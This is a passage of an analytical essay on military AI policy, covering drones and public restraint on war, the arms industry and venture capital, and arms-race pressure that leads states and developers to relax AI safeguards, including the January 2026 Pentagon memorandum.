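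These results are strong evidence against the claim that drones make the public eager for war. They are weaker evidence against the restraint argument as a whole, because the stories described single attacks on militants, while Mueller's rule concerns losses that mount over years. Few readers would have expected thousands of American deaths from a raid on a training camp, so using drones could not have reduced the expected deaths by much.

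The experiments also involved drones whose remote pilots were already out of danger. Letting such a drone choose its own targets would not save any more of its owner's soldiers in a single strike. Autonomy would weaken restraint mainly by letting a state use enough machines to fight a large war, including on the ground, with few of its own people at risk.

### Starting a war

Lower losses do not automatically lead to more wars, although a war in which few soldiers die may be easier to start. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 units to each. State A would have a 60% chance of winning it all, and each side would lose 10 units in the fighting. A expects 50 from a war and will accept any settlement worth at least that. B expects 30, so it will let A have up to 70. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both sides better off than fighting.

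Now suppose machines cut A's losses from war to 2. A then expects 58 from a war, so the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks to between 58 and 70. Peace is still possible, and A benefits even without a war because it can demand more. But with a narrower range, either side is more likely to ruin a deal by misjudging the other. Walsh and Schulzke use this bargaining theory, without these figures, to explain why drones could make conflict more likely.

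In *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that drones could help governments get their way without fighting. An enemy may doubt that a democracy will go on sacrificing soldiers, but has less reason to doubt that it will go on sending machines. Theorists of coercion have usually held that a threat is convincing when making it exposes a government to losses, as when it sends troops whose lives are then at stake. By that standard a drone is a weak threat, but Zegart's survey of 259 foreign military officers suggested that accepting such risks is less convincing than theorists had assumed. An enemy that believes the threat may give way, or it may decide to arm or to strike before the machines arrive.

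American drone strikes are the closest real-world test of whether leaders start more fights. Walsh and Schulzke cite a Bureau of Investigative Journalism count of around 421 US strikes in Pakistan from 2004. The United States also attacked targets in Yemen and Somalia, and it was not a declared party to the conflicts in any of the three countries. It carried out more than a hundred drone strikes in Pakistan in 2010, and it is hard to imagine a president sending paratroopers there that many times in a year.

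Some of those attacks might have happened anyway with other weapons. The United States fired cruise missiles at al Qaeda bases in Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, though it did not keep the attacks up. Mueller (2000), in *Public Opinion as a Constraint on U.S. Foreign Policy*, concluded from American deployments since 1941 that a president does not necessarily need public support before deploying troops. If so, a survey of the public may miss how machines affect the decision to fight, because that decision depends on the president's caution. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the first President Bush had commanders agree to a casualty limit, which Mueller translates into at most about 2,000 battle deaths.

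### Escalating a crisis

Once a crisis has begun, losing a machine may be less dangerous than losing a person. In 1995 a missile shot down the American pilot Scott O'Grady over Bosnia, and his six days evading capture became a major media event. Few people paid attention when the United States lost a Predator drone there that August.

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested whether losing a drone provokes a different response than losing a crewed aircraft. National security professionals played through a crisis in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft, which had a crew in some games and was a drone in others. The rest of the scenario stayed the same. Players who lost a drone responded with more restraint, and a separate survey experiment had a similar result. Nobody dies in a wargame, so the players felt little of the anger that a real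 death would cause.

A real crisis in 2019 followed a similar course. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved strikes in return. He then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

In Mueller's account of Lebanon in 1983, American deaths created pressure first to escalate and then to withdraw. After a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, polls found a sharp rise in the share of Americans who wanted to send more troops. That mood passed within days, and a few months later President Reagan pulled the force out. A state that loses machines instead of troops may avoid the anger that follows an attack, but it also avoids the later pressure to leave.

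The calming effect may also make incidents more frequent. If shooting down a drone is a smaller provocation, an opponent may do it more often, and the drone's owner may send it closer to the border. If crewed patrols led to ten incidents a year, each with a 10% chance of escalating, there would be one escalation a year on average. If drones halved the chance to 5% but tripled the number of incidents to thirty, the average would rise to 1.5. Lin-Greenberg's games show that the chance of escalation can fall, but they start after the aircraft has been hit, so they don't measure how often such incidents would happen. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry mainly about that frequency.

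### Prolonging a war

The evidence that low losses let a government keep fighting is stronger. Mueller's rule describes wars already under way, in which mounting casualties wore down support. Mueller also concluded from the record of American deployments that troops can stay on a peacekeeping mission "virtually indefinitely" if they are not being killed. American aircraft policed and bombed Iraq through the 1990s under presidents of both parties, with few American casualties and little dissent.

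Low risk can also weaken legal limits. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 American law, requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air campaign in Libya past the 60-day limit without approval. It argued that the operation did not count as hostilities, partly because it involved no American ground troops and little danger of American casualties. The Pentagon acknowledged 145 drone attacks in that campaign. Under this reading of the law, a war fought entirely with machines might never require a vote.

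Casualties do not always end wars, either. After heavy losses in Iraq, many Americans wanted to keep going so that the dead would not have died in vain, and in 2007 President George W. Bush sent more troops. A government that loses only machines has less reason to continue for the sake of past sacrifices. But it may continue anyway if Zegart is right that the ability to go on fighting cheaply makes its threats believable.

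### Whose deaths count

All of this concerns the losses of the side that has the machines. According to Walsh and Schulzke, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimates that drone strikes in Pakistan killed between 2,476 and 3,989 people, with civilians making up 11% to 39% of the casualties. The strikes put no drone pilot in danger. If the restraint argument is right, and the government would have stayed out of Pakistan had its own soldiers been at risk, it would have killed none of these people.

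Mueller doubts that civilian deaths restrain Americans much. In a 1988 poll, 79% said that the number of civilians who might die should be a very important consideration in using force, and 86% said the same of American lives. Mueller regards the concern for civilians as smugness or hypocrisy, given how little protest followed the civilian deaths from the Gulf War and the sanctions on Iraq.

Experimental results are more hopeful. Lawfare, a website on national security law, described an early experiment in which people read about a raid that would cause about 25 American casualties, a drone strike that would probably fail, or a drone strike that would kill civilians. Civilian deaths seemed to affect their support most. Walsh and Schulzke later found that people who had read that a weapon was accurate felt more regret when it killed civilians, apparently because they had expected it to perform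 better.

Concern for civilians may therefore replace some of the restraint that machines remove. It had some effect in Pakistan, where the United States tightened its rules for strikes from early 2012 as criticism of civilian deaths grew, and strikes fell from 73 in 2011 to 48 in 2012. But this restraint depends on people finding out who died, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect to become harder when fewer soldiers and journalists are present. A force of machines also has fewer people who might refuse an unlawful order. Concern for civilians does not protect enemy soldiers, and neither the polls nor the experiments included their deaths among the harms of using force.

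A weaker opponent that cannot kill the attacker's soldiers may attack other people instead. Simmons-Edler and colleagues predict more terrorism and assassination, since these would be among the few ways left to hurt the attacker. Some of the danger would then shift from the attacker's soldiers to its civilians.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues' main remedy is to ban the use of autonomous weapons without a meaningful human presence on the battlefield. Some soldiers would then still be at risk, which would preserve part of governments' reluctance to fight. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that armed forces have a duty to protect their personnel as far as they can, which makes it hard to justify endangering soldiers to make their government more careful. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also propose detailed public reports on how militaries use autonomous weapons, and independent observers in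 command centres. These measures put no soldier in danger, but they would restrain a government only if its voters cared about the people on the other side.

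## What firms gain from selling machines for war

An army that loses thousands of drones a month has to keep buying replacements, so their makers earn money for as long as the fighting lasts. Critics of the arms industry have long suspected that such income influences what governments buy and even whether they fight. The evidence that firms want large military budgets is much stronger than the evidence that they want wars. The suspicion also applies more to weapons makers than to a developer such as Anthropic, which earns very little of its money from the Pentagon.

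### Eisenhower's warning

President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, made the phrase "military-industrial complex" famous in his farewell speech on January 17, 1961. The speech, transcribed in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address*, is milder than its reputation. Eisenhower said that before the Second World War the United States had no arms industry, and ordinary manufacturers made weapons when needed. By 1961 it had a permanent arms industry and 3.5 million people in the defence establishment. Eisenhower accepted that the country needed both, but warned against their "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought".

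A country has a military-industrial complex when people who depend on military spending have enough influence to change what the government buys or how it sees its enemies, not merely when its army buys weapons. *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex* (Rosen, 1973) lists the core members as professional soldiers, the managers and owners of arms firms, officials whose careers depend on military spending, and legislators whose districts receive it. They don't need to conspire. An engineer who has designed bombers for twenty years may sincerely believe that the country needs more bombers. Eisenhower had this kind of unsought influence in mind.

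### How the established firms keep their orders

A maker of fighter jets has one main customer, its own government, and can't sell the jets to airlines if the government loses interest. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony, and expect the buyer to force prices down. The military history blog Naval Gazing (2024) argues that the Pentagon doesn't do this because it isn't trying to make a profit, and its contracting officials care more about staying out of trouble with their superiors. Smith's economic study *Defence Acquisition and Procurement* adds that the buyer is divided into "warring tribes", while the sellers have considerable political power.

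There are also few sellers. Michael Brenes and William Hartung's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* (Quincy Institute, 2024) counts more than fifty major American contractors in the 1980s and five now: Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. The five share well over $100 billion a year. The Pentagon cannot easily threaten to switch suppliers when it wants a submarine.

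The political scientist James Kurth explained why the same firms keep getting work. *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement* (Kurth, 1972) describes a "follow-on imperative", under which the government tends to give a firm a new contract for a similar product when one of its large production lines is about to run out of work. *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do* (Kurth, 1984) also describes a "bail-out" imperative, under which the government supports a weapons producer in financial trouble. Kurth tested these ideas on the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations and found that they explained many of them, but not the decision to build missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which strategy and bureaucratic rivalry explained better.

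A follow-on order can be worthwhile. The Heritage Foundation's *Maintaining the Superiority of America's Defense Industrial Base* points out that skilled workers are hard to win back once they leave, and expensive to retrain after a long gap. An order that keeps a factory open may therefore protect the country against losing these workers as well as profit the owner, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason led to the order. Rosen suggested making large production decisions when the factories are already busy, so that the need for work has less influence on those decisions.

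Firms also gain more from lobbying than individual taxpayers would gain from resisting it. Suppose a company wants a $1 billion order that the country doesn't need. Spread over 150 million taxpayers, the order costs each of them less than $7, and hardly anyone will write to Congress over that. The company can spend millions on lobbyists and campaign donations and still make a large profit. *The Military-Industrial Complex*, a Mercatus Center paper, describes this imbalance and adds that politicians also extract benefits from the firms. However, Rosen found that members of Congress from districts dependent on defence were not significantly more hawkish than others. That finding is more than fifty years old, but it counts against the idea that local contracts alone lead members to vote for a tougher foreign policy.

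Officials who move to industry bring contacts as well as knowledge, and an official who hopes for such a job may be reluctant to offend a future employer. Brenes and Hartung describe a loophole in the American limits on former officers lobbying their old offices. The limits don't apply to those who join venture capital firms with large investments in military technology, because they don't count as lobbyists. The political theorist Elke Schwarz reports in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025) that more than fifty former Pentagon officials work for such firms.

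Sellers may also help define the need they later meet. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired a national commission on AI whose 2021 report urged the government to buy AI more quickly. Schwarz notes that Schmidt has invested in several military ventures, including the AI company Rebellion Defense. Contractors also fund some of the policy institutes that advise on military spending, a channel of influence that *The Military-Industrial Complex and US Military Spending After 9/11* examines. On a small scale, the 2025 AI contracts gave developers a similar role by having them forecast the risks of future models for the Pentagon, which the AI Now Institute criticises as a conflict of interest. Such conflicts are hard to avoid altogether because the people who understand a new technology best often have a stake in it.

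### Repeat sales and subscriptions

A seller's income depends much more on fighting when the machines are replaceable. Suppose an army keeps 10,000 drones at $5,000 each and replaces a fifth of them every year because they break or become obsolete. It spends $10 million a year. If it uses up 10,000 drones a month in a war, it spends $600 million a year, sixty times as much.

An air force with 300 fighter jets that each last thirty years buys ten a year in peacetime. If a war destroys another ten a year, its orders double, and the manufacturer may take years to deliver the extra aircraft. The jet maker still earns far more in total than the drone maker, but war increases the drone maker's earnings by a far larger percentage.

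The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to buy thousands of small autonomous systems within two years. Schwarz calls this a pipeline of "repeat custom" for manufacturers such as Anduril. But higher sales do not guarantee high profits, because many workshops can assemble an FPV drone and the Pentagon wants to pay less for later batches. Competition could leave manufacturers with thin margins, with most of the money going to the suppliers of motors and batteries.

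Selling software may be more profitable than selling machines. If a company charges $500 a year for the software on each of the army's 10,000 drones, it collects $5 million a year without having to buy motors. That is half of what the army spends on the drones themselves in peacetime. The army would also find it hard to replace the company once staff had trained on its program and connected their data to it. When Palantir went public in 2020, it told investors that it was working towards becoming "the central operating system for all US defense programs".

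A software subscription brings in the same revenue in war and peace. A company that sells mainly software therefore has less to gain from a war than one that sells drones, unless it charges for each use. It benefits more from a large force that stays permanently ready.

### Why venture investors are in a hurry

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them at a large profit, usually within ten to twelve years. Most of the companies disappoint. Schwarz cites an estimate that 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns. Suppose a fund puts $2 million into each of fifty companies and wants to turn its $100 million into $500 million. By that estimate, three of the companies must bring in $300 million, or $100 million each, which is fifty times what the fund paid.

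An investor might get back ten or fifteen times the original stake when a bigger company buys a software business, but usually only one or two times the stake when a large contractor buys a military startup. To return more, the startup has to grow until it can sell its shares on the stock market. In 2024 Anduril was seeking money at a valuation of $12.5 billion. An investor who joined at that price and wanted ten times the money back would need Anduril to be worth at least $125 billion.

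Startups typically raise money every twelve to eighteen months, but an ordinary Pentagon contract has often taken eighteen to twenty-four months to complete. In *Mobilize the Modern Defense Industrial Base*, a Hoover Institution report that favours more private money in defence, Raymond and Berkenstock say that these companies need conditional contracts more than research money, because the promise of future revenue helps them raise their next round of funding. Critics and supporters thus agree on how the industry works, but Schwarz worries that the pressure for growth leads companies to promise too much and the Pentagon to buy with less oversight.

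Private investors supply a lot of money, but nobody knows exactly how much. Brenes and Hartung found newspaper estimates ranging from about $6 billion a year for military and aerospace companies to $33 billion in 2022 for military startups. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in which companies are counted as military. In Europe, venture investment in defence rose by around 130% in 2025, according to Phenomenal World (2026).

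Silicon Valley has long had an interest in war. The anthropologist Roberto González, whose work Schwarz draws on, notes that the missile maker Lockheed was the region's largest employer until the 1990s. The Pentagon then decided what it wanted, and the companies built it. Schwarz argues that investors now try to set the direction themselves.

Firms that sell military AI don't always succeed. Rebellion Defense reached a valuation of $1 billion within two years of its founding, with Eric Schmidt's backing and $150 million of venture capital. It hired lobbyists and former Pentagon staff, and staked its future on winning a contract for software to detect battlefield threats. In 2023 the Pentagon turned the company down, and Rebellion's chief executive resigned.

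### Whether new firms will lower costs

New firms could make the arms market work better. The established contractors have a poor record on cost, and the military can buy fewer weapons when each one is expensive. The United States planned to buy 132 B-2 bombers but got 21, and planned to buy 750 F-22 fighters but got 187, according to the Stimson Center's *Welcome to the Defense Death Spiral*. Companies with private backing can develop a product before the Pentagon orders it, and Fortune (2025) reports that they have moved faster than the established contractors as demand for drones grew faster than the usual suppliers could meet it.

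Some newcomers had to sue for the chance to compete. In 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force over rocket contracts awarded without competition, and dropped the case when the Air Force opened the bidding. Palantir won a similar case against the Army in 2016 and later won a large contract for the disputed system. Private funding also shifts some of the risk from the public to investors. Rebellion's investors bore the loss when it failed to win its contract, but taxpayers usually pay when a large contractor runs over budget.

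The savings may be smaller than the companies suggest. Anduril told potential investors that it would save taxpayers hundreds of billions of dollars a year while making tens of billions for itself. The 2027 defence bill is about $1.07 trillion, and even $200 billion in savings would roughly equal the bill's spending on military pay and benefits. Brenes and Hartung also expect successful startups to buy up weaker ones, which could leave the Pentagon dependent on a new group of giant companies and feeling obliged to rescue them. The new firms could therefore lower prices at first and raise them once they had fewer competitors.

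Lower prices may also lead the military to buy and use more weapons. This would be good for a country defending itself with too few weapons. It would be less welcome if the restraint argument is right that governments fight more readily when losing equipment costs less.

### Whether arms firms want war

An arms firm can profit without a war. It earns as much from a missile that is scrapped after ten years in a depot as from one that is fired. If the unused missile helped deter an attack, the public gained too. Eisenhower wanted American arms to be "mighty" so that no enemy would risk attacking.

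There is strong evidence that firms benefit from readiness and try to get more of it. They lobby for larger budgets and long contracts, and governments have their own reasons to agree. The Senate Appropriations Committee wants the Pentagon to give industry consistent signals about future demand so that firms will invest in production. The administration asked for $43.4 billion to start multiyear contracts for important munitions in 2027. The committee supports such contracts where they suit the product, but warns that too many would commit money the Pentagon may need for something else.

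War can bring firms more revenue because the government has to replace the weapons used in the fighting. Firms can also use it to test and advertise their products. The Quincy Institute's *How VC is Busting the Military Industrial Complex* (2024) goes further and predicts that new weapons will "generate demand for battlefield testing grounds". Companies have tested drones in Ukraine, and Schmidt has financed startups there. But Russia started that war, and the companies' use of it does not show that they wanted it.

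Combat can also ruin a product's reputation. Brenes and Hartung cite a Wall Street Journal investigation that found most small drones from American startups performed badly in Ukraine. Users called them expensive, unreliable and hard to repair, and the Ukrainians turned to Chinese models. A company with an unproven weapon may gain more from the fear of a war than from the war itself. Schwarz argues that venture investors can also profit from that fear, because they may sell their shares before anyone learns whether the predicted crisis will come.

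War may also be bad for business in general. The studies that Rosen collected found that American share prices rose in response to steps towards ending the Vietnam War, which suggests that investors expected peace to raise profits. This is evidence against the claim that capitalists as a class want war. It is weaker evidence about arms makers, since their shares can fall while the market average rises.

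The claim that firms lobby for particular wars has the weakest support. The encyclopedia entry *Military-Industrial Complex* reports that critics of the 2003 invasion of Iraq thought it was no coincidence that contracts went to Halliburton, a company linked to Vice President Dick Cheney. But a company that profits from a war has not necessarily caused it. Better evidence would be records showing that the company pressed for the invasion, or that officials changed their position as a result.

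Firms could still make war more likely without asking for it. Rosen concluded that the military-industrial complex influences policy mainly through its members' exaggerated view of threats, which they come to believe because it suits their interests. Today the threat is China, which the report of Schmidt's commission mentions 604 times. Brenes and Hartung give the example of Mike Gallagher, a congressman who called for a rapid military build-up against China and joined Palantir after leaving office. Gallagher may have held those views regardless of any job, and China may be as dangerous as he thinks. A company can be both self-interested and right about a threat, which makes this kind of influence hard to detect.

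### Why AI developers are different

Developers of general-purpose AI sell mostly to people and businesses with no connection to war. If Anthropic takes in $17 billion in a quarter, the $200 million ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon award would be about 1.2% of that, and the Pentagon is unlikely to spend the full amount in a single quarter.

The contract mattered more to Anthropic when it signed, because the company was much smaller in 2025. For a developer that takes in $1.4 billion a quarter, the same ceiling would be about 14% of quarterly revenue.

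Future sales could be much larger. Phenomenal World suggests that technology firms are turning to the Pentagon because AI is not yet profitable enough. If the Pentagon spent 1% of its $1.07 trillion on general-purpose models and divided the money equally among four developers, each would receive about $2.7 billion a year. That would add only 4% to the revenue of a developer that takes in $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, as in the example above. Sales on that scale would help, but they would not solve a profitability problem.

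War can also harm these companies. Marshall (2026) notes that during the war with Iran, Tehran named the Gulf outposts of American technology firms as legitimate military targets. A developer that depends on data centres in the region could lose far more from an attack on one than it earns from the Pentagon.

Developers may have other reasons to want military work. A company whose models run on classified networks learns what the government needs and is well placed to win work from other agencies. Officials may also listen to it more when they write rules for AI. Investors may see a Pentagon contract as proof that the product is reliable. If a developer is worth $500 billion and the contract raises that by 0.1%, its owners gain $500 million, more than twice the contract's ceiling. There is little direct evidence of how much these motives matter inside the companies.

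Fear of exclusion may be a stronger motive than any of these gains. Many large businesses both buy AI and sell to the Pentagon, and they may drop a developer that the government has declared a security risk. Anthropic alleges that it lost business this way in 2026. A developer that doesn't need the Pentagon's money can therefore still be afraid to refuse its terms.

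## How arms races push states and firms to relax safeguards

The Pentagon fears that a rival will field better military AI first. Officials who take this fear seriously may see a safeguard that delays or limits a weapon as giving the rival an advantage. Officials in rival states can reason the same way, so each side may drop safeguards that both would rather keep. The strength of this pressure depends mostly on what a state would gain by moving first and how badly a rushed weapon could hurt its own side.

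### What counts as an arms race

Two countries can both buy new weapons without being in an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. Under it, two or more states of roughly comparable strength must raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10%. An air force that replaces its old jets on schedule is therefore modernising, not arms racing, even if it has a particular enemy in mind.

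Commercial competition differs from an arms race because OpenAI and Google would compete for customers even if no country had an enemy. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the leading companies compete for profit, measure success by revenue and market share, and are not building weapons. This competition becomes part of a military rivalry when governments buy the companies' models for their armed forces.

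Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, concluded in 2021 that there was no AI arms race. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and spoke of an "adoption competition", whose outcome depends on how well each military organisation takes up the technology.

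The Pentagon's $1.5 trillion budget request for 2027 fits the label better, since it is 42% larger than this year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government. But DefenseScoop (2026) reported that $350 billion of it depended on the one-off procedure that Senate appropriators dislike. Without that money, the increase is about 9% before inflation. China's official defence budget has been growing by about 7% a year, though many outsiders think the true total is higher. Neither rate quite reaches Wallace's threshold. The 240-fold rise for the Defense Autonomous Working Group is also less dramatic than it looks, because a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all uncrewed programmes, including their training and maintenance.

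Spending is a poor guide to safeguards. An army that stops requiring an officer to approve each strike may save money. Two rival states could both drop that rule, and Wallace's test would not detect it. Scharre, who prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, also thinks it is dangerous whatever its name.

### The security dilemma in numbers

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma, in which many steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. If they respond in kind, the first state may end up no safer than before, even though nobody wanted a war. Scharre gives an example from the First World War, when Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides then suffered from gas, and neither army gained much from it.

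Suppose states A and B each require a person to approve every attack. Either could automate instead, letting its machines attack without waiting for approval. The payoffs in the table are invented, and a higher number is better for the state that gets it.

| | B restrains | B automates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A automates | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

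A does better by automating, whether or not B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if B automates. The same is true for B, so both automate and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because A gains by automating even if A is certain that B will keep a promise not to.

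In 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster than people could, even if those decisions were bad. Stock traders faced similar pressure and automated to keep up with one another, and prices sometimes crashed within minutes. Regulators responded with rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too quickly, but Scharre notes that no regulator has that power over states.

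The table describes a single choice, but states can watch each other and respond. If B notices A's automation after a year and copies it, A gains one point in the first year and loses one in every later year, compared with mutual restraint. If B takes three years to notice, A does not fall behind overall until the seventh year. A government that expects a war within five years, or an election within two, may then be tempted to automate. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when each side can quickly detect what the other is doing.

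### When trust would be enough

Now suppose a state gains less by automating alone. Its rival might copy the technology within weeks, or the new machines might make serious mistakes. In the next table, the payoff for automating against a restrained rival falls from 4 to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| | B restrains | B automates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |
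| A automates | A gets 2, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but can each catch a hare alone. A now prefers restraint if B also chooses it. If A thinks B will choose restraint with probability *p*, the expected value of restraint for A is 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. The value of automating is 2 whatever B does. A should therefore choose restraint if *p* is more than one half. Both states could still automate, but only because each doubts that the other will choose restraint.

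Whether a promise of restraint helps depends on which table is closer to the truth. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). With no penalty for breaking it, such a statement would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can help in a stag hunt if it makes each government believe the other will probably show restraint. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Without those details, an officer who approves a target every few seconds might count as "involved".

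Checking whether the promise was kept would also be hard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares AI with nuclear missiles. Under a treaty that banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked the same from outside, inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Two drones may differ only in their software, which a technician could change after the inspectors left. The missing antennas on the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia were physical evidence of autonomy, but investigators found this evidence only in the wreckage.

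### A model of teams in a hurry

Safety can also suffer during development, when each team is trying to finish before the others. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. They had in mind a race to build the first very powerful AI, but thought the model could apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team in the model has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

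Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and each team knows both figures. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.3. The weaker team can then win by cutting its own safety to 0.19, which gives it a score of 0.31. Its AI would have only a 19% chance of success, but the team takes the gamble because defeat is worth nothing to it. With no precautions, the weaker team would score 0.5, so the leader needs that score to be sure of winning. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3 and wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If the weaker team's capability were 0.7, the lead would be only 0.1. The leader would then have to cut its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be 90%.

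When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity fell to 0.5, a team leading by 0.3 could keep its safety at 0.6. The weaker team would then benefit somewhat if the leader succeeded, so it would take smaller risks to prevent that.

The number of teams and what they know also affect the danger. The figures below come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with *e* = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

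| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two racing teams are safer when neither knows which is ahead, because neither knows whether it needs to take risks. Each expects to win half the time. If a team gives up one percentage point of safety, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it also runs an extra point of risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it gains nothing. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a much stronger reason to cut its precautions.

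Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case, only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

Knowing more about a rival makes restraint easier in the stag hunt but increases the danger in the model, because the two involve different kinds of information. A state in a stag hunt needs to know whether its rival is keeping its safeguards, whereas the danger in the model comes from knowing how capable the rival is. In practice, an inspector who checks a rival's safeguards would probably learn something about its capability as well.

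### Weapons that fail their owner

In this model, a team that causes a disaster is no worse off than if a hated rival had won. But an army whose drones attack its own trucks is worse off than one that bought its drones a year later. If the model scored such a failure as −1 for the team responsible and left everything else unchanged, then with *e* = 1 the weaker team would rather lose than win with a safety level below 0.5. A leader with a lead of 0.3 could then keep its safety at 0.8 instead of 0.3.

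Militaries have a reason to test what they buy, since, as Scharre notes, they want weapons they can trust. He adds that they often make equipment tougher than the civilian version, even if it becomes heavier or harder to use. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology goes further and argues that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI".

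But armed forces also tolerate many accidents. Accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the force. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to fly like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Its developers had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. No foreign rival was about to field a better tiltrotor, so a deadline can lead a military to skip tests it has reason to run even without an arms race.

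Good testing also does little to prevent misuse. A targeting system that passes every test will help its operators hit whatever they select, including people the law protects. Wanting weapons that work therefore gives an army no reason to respect a developer's usage policy.

### The memorandum of January 2026

Race reasoning was common in Washington long before the dispute with Anthropic. In 2021 the AI commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Leaders in both parties talk this way. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz on the need to outrace China and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer on the danger of falling behind it "everywhere".

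On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned this reasoning into orders. The Department of War (2026) issued them as a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". The deadlines were short:

| Deadline | Order |
| --- | --- |
| 30 days after a model's public release | Be able to deploy the model in the Pentagon |
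| 30 days after the memorandum | Each military department and command picks at least three AI projects to speed up |
| 90 days after the memorandum | Set benchmarks for models' "objectivity", as a main criterion for buying them |
| 180 days after the memorandum (July 8) | Put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services |

In a memorandum, Hegseth told the Pentagon to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully do what people intend. The memorandum contains no estimate of either risk, so readers can't check the comparison. Hegseth also listed testing and certification as possible "blockers", along with contracting and hiring rules, and set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

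The 30-day rule puts pressure on developers as well as officials. Suppose a developer wants two months to check how a new model behaves on classified work, and a competitor is ready in three weeks. Hegseth made fast delivery a primary criterion for future purchases, so the careful developer would be at a disadvantage. There are good reasons to update quickly, since a newer model may be more reliable and an old one may have known flaws, but the rule doesn't require anyone to finish testing by the deadline.

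The memorandum gives much of this work to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon renamed in November, as Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports. The office is also responsible for the safe use of AI. Oliverio describes a Government Accountability Office audit that found the office had filled three of its ten posts for responsible AI by February 2026. The Pentagon had yet to complete 29 of its 64 planned efforts in this area by April. Some of the neglect began before the memorandum. The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

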